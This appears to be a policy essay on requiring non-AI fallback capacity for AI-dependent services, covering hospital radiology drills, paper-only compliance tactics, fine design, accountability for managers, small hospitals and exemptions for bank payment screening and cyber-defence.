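None of this evidence depends on the AI company, which is an advantage because proving compliance with rules about the AI system itself can require the company's help. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm that builds hiring software on another company's model remains responsible for complying with the AI Act, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove that it does. A hospital needs no information about its AI model to prove that its staff read 36 scans an hour without it.

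### Complying on paper only

A hospital could satisfy much of the specimen's wording without being able to cope. These are some of the easier ways:

| What the file shows | What is really happening | How an auditor could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four radiologists can read every urgent scan | The hospital has narrowed its definition of "urgent" | Compare the share of urgent scans before and after the rule |
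| A fifth radiologist is on call | The same person is on call for two other hospitals with the same AI | Call out all three standbys at once |
| The department passed its drill | Managers chose a slow day and brought in extra staff | Compare that day's scans and rota with a normal busy day |
| The fallback uses no AI | The AI still sorts the queue in the background | Disconnect the AI completely and watch what stops |
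| The hospital is fixing a known fault | It has postponed the deadline every year | Read the earlier versions of the plan |

Hospitals will be most tempted to change the definition of "urgent", because doing so costs them nothing. Four out-of-practice radiologists who can together read 32 scans an hour would fail the test if 36 scans an hour counted as urgent, but pass if only 30 did. The regulator should therefore write the definition, or at least require hospitals to report any change to it.

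NERC's standard lets planners revise a corrective action plan in later years if the planned grid still meets the requirements. New lines can take a decade to build, so some flexibility makes sense. A hospital can train or hire cover for a radiologist much sooner, so one extension should be enough.

### Making compliance cheaper than a fine

A fine has to be larger than the yearly savings from breaking the rule, because audits are infrequent. Suppose a hospital saves $500,000 a year by not employing a fifth radiologist. If an audit takes place every three years and has an 88 percent chance of catching the shortfall, the expected fine per year is about 29 percent of the full amount. The fine would have to exceed about $1.7 million for compliance to be cheaper.

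Fining a hospital $1.7 million would hurt its patients, though, and a public hospital would only be returning public money. A better penalty might be for the regulator to forbid the hospital to cut reading staff or give AI any new urgent work until it passes a drill. Grid operators face a similar limit when they reduce the power on a line because the rest of the grid could not cope with losing that line.

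Holding individuals responsible may also work better than fines. British financial firms already have named senior managers who answer for important services. Shelby argues that a manager who cannot describe the fallback for a critical AI system has an accountability gap as well as a technical problem. Hospitals could do the same without waiting for a law.

Some regulators could begin soon too. British financial regulators could declare the loss of a major AI supplier a severe but plausible scenario that every bank must test, and EU supervisors could ask for the same in the yearly tests under DORA. Neither step would guarantee a non-AI fallback, but banks would have to find out whether they had one.

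### Whether the rule should fix only the outcome

The Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write rules specifically for AI because the technology changes within months, and Shelby calls that position coherent. A detailed technical rule could soon force hospitals to maintain methods that no longer make sense. Regulators can avoid this by stating the result they want and letting each service decide how to achieve it.

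Most of the specimen already works that way. It sets how many urgent scans the department must read and how fast, but the hospital can meet that requirement by hiring a fifth radiologist, training the four it has or contracting with another hospital. The detailed parts, which cover tests and evidence, are harder to drop. Major AI outages are rare, and a regulator that waited for one would learn of a failure only after patients had been harmed.

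The ban on AI in the fallback is more open to challenge. If years of records showed that two AI systems almost never failed together, using the second as the fallback might protect patients better than relying on tired people. Nobody has such records yet, so a regulator could keep the ban and review it every three years.

A ban also needs a definition of AI. The EU's 2026 regulation lists expert systems and some search and optimisation software as types of AI, although the AI Act's preamble excludes simple rules written entirely by people. A bank's old payment rules might or might not count as AI, depending on how complicated they are. The specimen reduces the problem by also banning anything that the assumed event would disable, which is what matters most. For everything else, the regulator could define an AI model as one that learned its behaviour from data.

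### Small providers

A department with one radiologist cannot run the same drills as a large hospital. Exempting small hospitals would be simple, but some of them are the only emergency department for many miles, so their patients would have nowhere else to go if the AI failed.

The European Union's 2026 regulation lets smaller AI companies submit simpler technical documents and scale their quality systems to their size, but still requires them to provide the same level of protection. A fallback rule could likewise give small hospitals a short standard form and more time to comply, while keeping the 60-minute limit for urgent scans. If no hospital with a different AI is near enough to share a standby, public money may be the only realistic solution, because a fine would not help the hospital get a radiologist.

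### Services that people cannot run by hand

Some work is too fast or too large for people. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and its fixed rules hold one in a thousand for review. Reviewing those 10,000 payments at five minutes each would occupy about 104 analysts for a full working day. If the rules held one in a hundred, the bank would need more than a thousand analysts. Here the rules are the real fallback, and the regulator would have to decide how much crime it is willing to let through in an emergency.

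Cyber-defence is harder still. Shelby cites a joint statement from May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned that advanced AI models are already better than skilled people at cyberattacks, as well as faster and cheaper. A human team could not replace a defensive AI against such an attacker, so the minimum service would have to be something the organisation can do without defeating the attacker, such as disconnecting from outside networks and continuing a few essential tasks offline.

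If even that is impossible, the regulator can grant a temporary exemption with conditions. The service might have to use two suppliers with separate data centres, prove that it can stop safely, and tell the public that it has no other backup. It should also have to show each year that it has looked for a non-AI method.

The exemption should be hardest to get for a service that once had a fallback and gave it up. A regulator could require a bank to give notice before it retires its payment rules, while the rules still work and the bank still employs the analysts who understand them.
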